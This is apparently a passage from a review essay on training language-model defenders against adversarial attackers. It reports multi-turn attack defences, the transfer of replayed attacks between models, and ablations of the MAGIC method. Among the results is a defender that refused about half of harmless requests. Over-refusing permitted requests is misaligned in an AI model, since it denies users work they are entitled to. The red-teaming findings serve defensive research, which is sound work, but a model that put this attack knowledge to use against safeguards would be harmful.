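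A difference in tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with the failure of memory in *Reading the Room*. Wynn's newcomer had to infer a hidden rule from a record of earlier debates, while a defender facing repeated suspicious attempts may only need to notice the pattern. Remembering those attempts can make the defender more cautious with the same attacker without improving its response to the next attacker's first attempt. It could also make the defender more suspicious of honest people who repeat a request.

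In *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), a group of agents uses memory more actively. The agents detect attacks, misdirect the attacker, analyse what happened and update the defence for later turns. In tests on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, attacks succeeded less often than against existing defences and required more resources.

A lesson from one attack may not protect against others. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling defenders to distrust later additions that contradicted the main material. Across six scenarios, this reduced successful attacks from 40.7% to 25.9%. It eliminated them in two scenarios but had no effect in another, where the defender had to protect a previous user's password.

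Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attacks from earlier battles. The attacks worked again 67.2% of the time against the model they had defeated, but only 11.8% against the other two models. A defender can look safe against recorded attacks because the attacker developed them for a different model. This is a reason to give *RvB*'s 45% against a live attacker more weight than its near-perfect scores on fixed benchmarks.

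Training against a single attacker may also leave many weaknesses undiscovered. Jain and colleagues combined the results from three attacking models and found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single attacker found, although this took three times as many battles.

### Resisting bad arguments and accepting good ones

Training against a good opponent may help partly because the defender learns when not to refuse. Wen and colleagues tested this by removing parts of *MAGIC*. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 7B on disguised requests, some harmful and some harmless.

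| Training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 70.1% | 99.2% |
| Defender trained without an attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% |
| Defender trained against a fixed attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% |
| Attacker without its initial training | 8.0% | 87.6% |
| Full *MAGIC* | 19.8% | 96.8% |

The full method let through more harmful requests than any of the simpler forms of training, but its defender also answered more of the harmless ones. This doesn't show that the defender had become better at telling the two apart. On an equal mix of harmful and harmless requests, it would have handled 88.5% correctly, compared with about 89% after training against a fixed attacker and 90% after training against an attacker without initial training. Training without any attacker would have given about 68%, because that defender answered only half of the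 harmless requests. On this test, having an attacker helped a lot, but training the attacker as well mainly made the defender more willing to answer.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found a similar trade-off when models were deciding whether to change an answer. Models trained only to resist misleading persuasion were less likely to accept misinformation or abandon their answers under pressure, but also less willing to accept useful corrections. Models trained only to accept good persuasion had the opposite problem. Only the balanced method, which trained models on both kinds of case, consistently improved both abilities.

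This result is more relevant to debates about truth than the safety contests are, because the model has to decide when the other side is right. It also suggests why winning alone is a poor training goal for a debater. If every change of position counts as a defeat, training does not teach the model which arguments should change its mind.
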